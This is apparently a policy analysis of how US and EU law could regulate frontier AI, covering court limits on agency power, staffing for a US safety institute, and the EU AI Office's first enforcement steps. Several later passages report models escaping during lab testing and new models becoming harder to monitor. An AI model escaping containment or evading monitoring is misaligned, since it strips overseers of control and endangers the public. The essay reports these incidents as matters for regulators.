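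Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so expressly. A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. Bullock notes that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. That is a fairly clear grant of power. The draft would also have let CAISI make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run its auditing system. If CAISI used that clause to make a developer follow an auditor's advice, the developer could argue that running an auditing system does not include telling companies how to build models.

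The developer would also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance. An order to stop training a frontier model could easily count as such a decision. Broad wording therefore helps a law keep up with technology only if Congress also names the strongest powers it wants officials to have.

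Two other decisions affect the proposals. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helps to run, because a federal agency kept control of the decisions. Under that reasoning, private verifiers who report to the Commerce Department look safe, but Hadfield and Clark's private regulators look less so because they would write and enforce rules themselves. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury before the government can fine them. AI companies facing fines of $1 million a day would probably demand a jury too, so Congress would be wise to have officials seek large fines in ordinary courts.

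Litigation takes time even when the government wins. X Corp. sued in September 2023 and won its appeal a year later. Judges can suspend a law while they consider it, so one legally doubtful clause could delay the whole system if other duties depend on that clause.

### Building a regulator

CAISI would have a lot to learn. In 2024 Congress gave its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for the year. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year and moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. Mehta notes that CAISI currently has no power to make companies report incidents, and that the administration shifted the center's focus towards standards and innovation in 2025.

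If CAISI spent half of the $100 million on staff, and each specialist cost $400,000 a year including benefits and equipment, it could employ 125 specialists. That may be enough to examine five leading developers, but the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, which helps explain why Khan expects a shortage of skilled staff. Congress already lets financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more, and could do the same for CAISI. An authorization also only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately each year.

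Bullock argues that this work has to begin before a crisis. He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, which may leave little time to build a regulator. He favors passing a law even if the Commerce Department enforced it badly at first, because officials would then have clear powers to use once they took the danger seriously.

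The Fable 5 episode supports him, because officials had to improvise with export law. An agency set up for today's models may, however, hire the wrong specialists and defend outdated tests. That is a reason to make CAISI publish its methods and replace them regularly, but a weak reason to wait, because an agency with some experience can retrain its staff faster than a new one can recruit them. Congress could also expand CAISI's budget and testing staff now, while it debates licences and preemption.

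### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU has already faced many of these problems. Drafting of the AI Act began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. For the first year after that, the AI Office could deal with developers only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

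| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus postpones many duties on high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| October 2026 | It questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins |
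| November 2026 | The Commission asks both companies for more details |
| Early December 2026 | The Commission is still assessing their replies |

During that informal year, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The office can now demand documents and access. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

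### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the new dates. Most duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or policing, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gave providers of existing systems that generate images, sound or text until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated.

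One reason was that the technical standards were late. These standards were supposed to give companies practical ways to comply, according to a text from the Council of the EU. The FRONTIER Act could face the same problem, because its heaviest duty depends on licensed verifiers who do not exist yet.

The law firm Steptoe points out that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's powers to supervise some products built on these models, and it banned AI systems that create sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. Critics are right that the Omnibus was a retreat on high-risk uses, but the rules for frontier models took effect on schedule.

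Schwab and colleagues describe Anton Leicht's broader criticism that the AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers. Events since August neither confirm nor refute this, because the AI Office has so far used its powers only to ask questions.

### The AI Office's first four months

The requests of 24 August went to providers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler adds that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

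The questions about the break-ins followed in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

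*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the replies.

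California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, under general nuisance and unfair competition laws. The EU had a law written for advanced AI but had not opened a formal case by then. The comparison suggests that a specialized law does not speed up enforcement unless the regulator has enough staff, although careful investigation takes time and a rushed decision might not survive in court.

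The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Virkkunen gave a similar figure in June. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that she told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff worked in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Five members of the Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists additional help, including 60 independent experts and confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

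More staff would also let the office check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if the answers are unsatisfactory.

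### Testing outside the market

The Commission's biggest legal problem is that the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law extends to such research. The Commission has a stronger case if the companies used the same models, or closely related ones, in products they already sold in Europe.

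A decision against the companies could change how they work everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that developers can give European customers extra paperwork while selling the same model worldwide. Developers can do this under many disclosure rules, but a company that tests its models in California cannot build a secure sandbox only for Europeans.

If the courts side with the companies, the EU will have strict rules for models on the market but very few for internal testing, the stage at which the summer's accidents happened. Legislators would have to amend the Act to close that gap. They can act fairly quickly, since the Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. But the Omnibus mainly gave companies more time, and an amendment extending the Act to internal testing would probably meet much more resistance.
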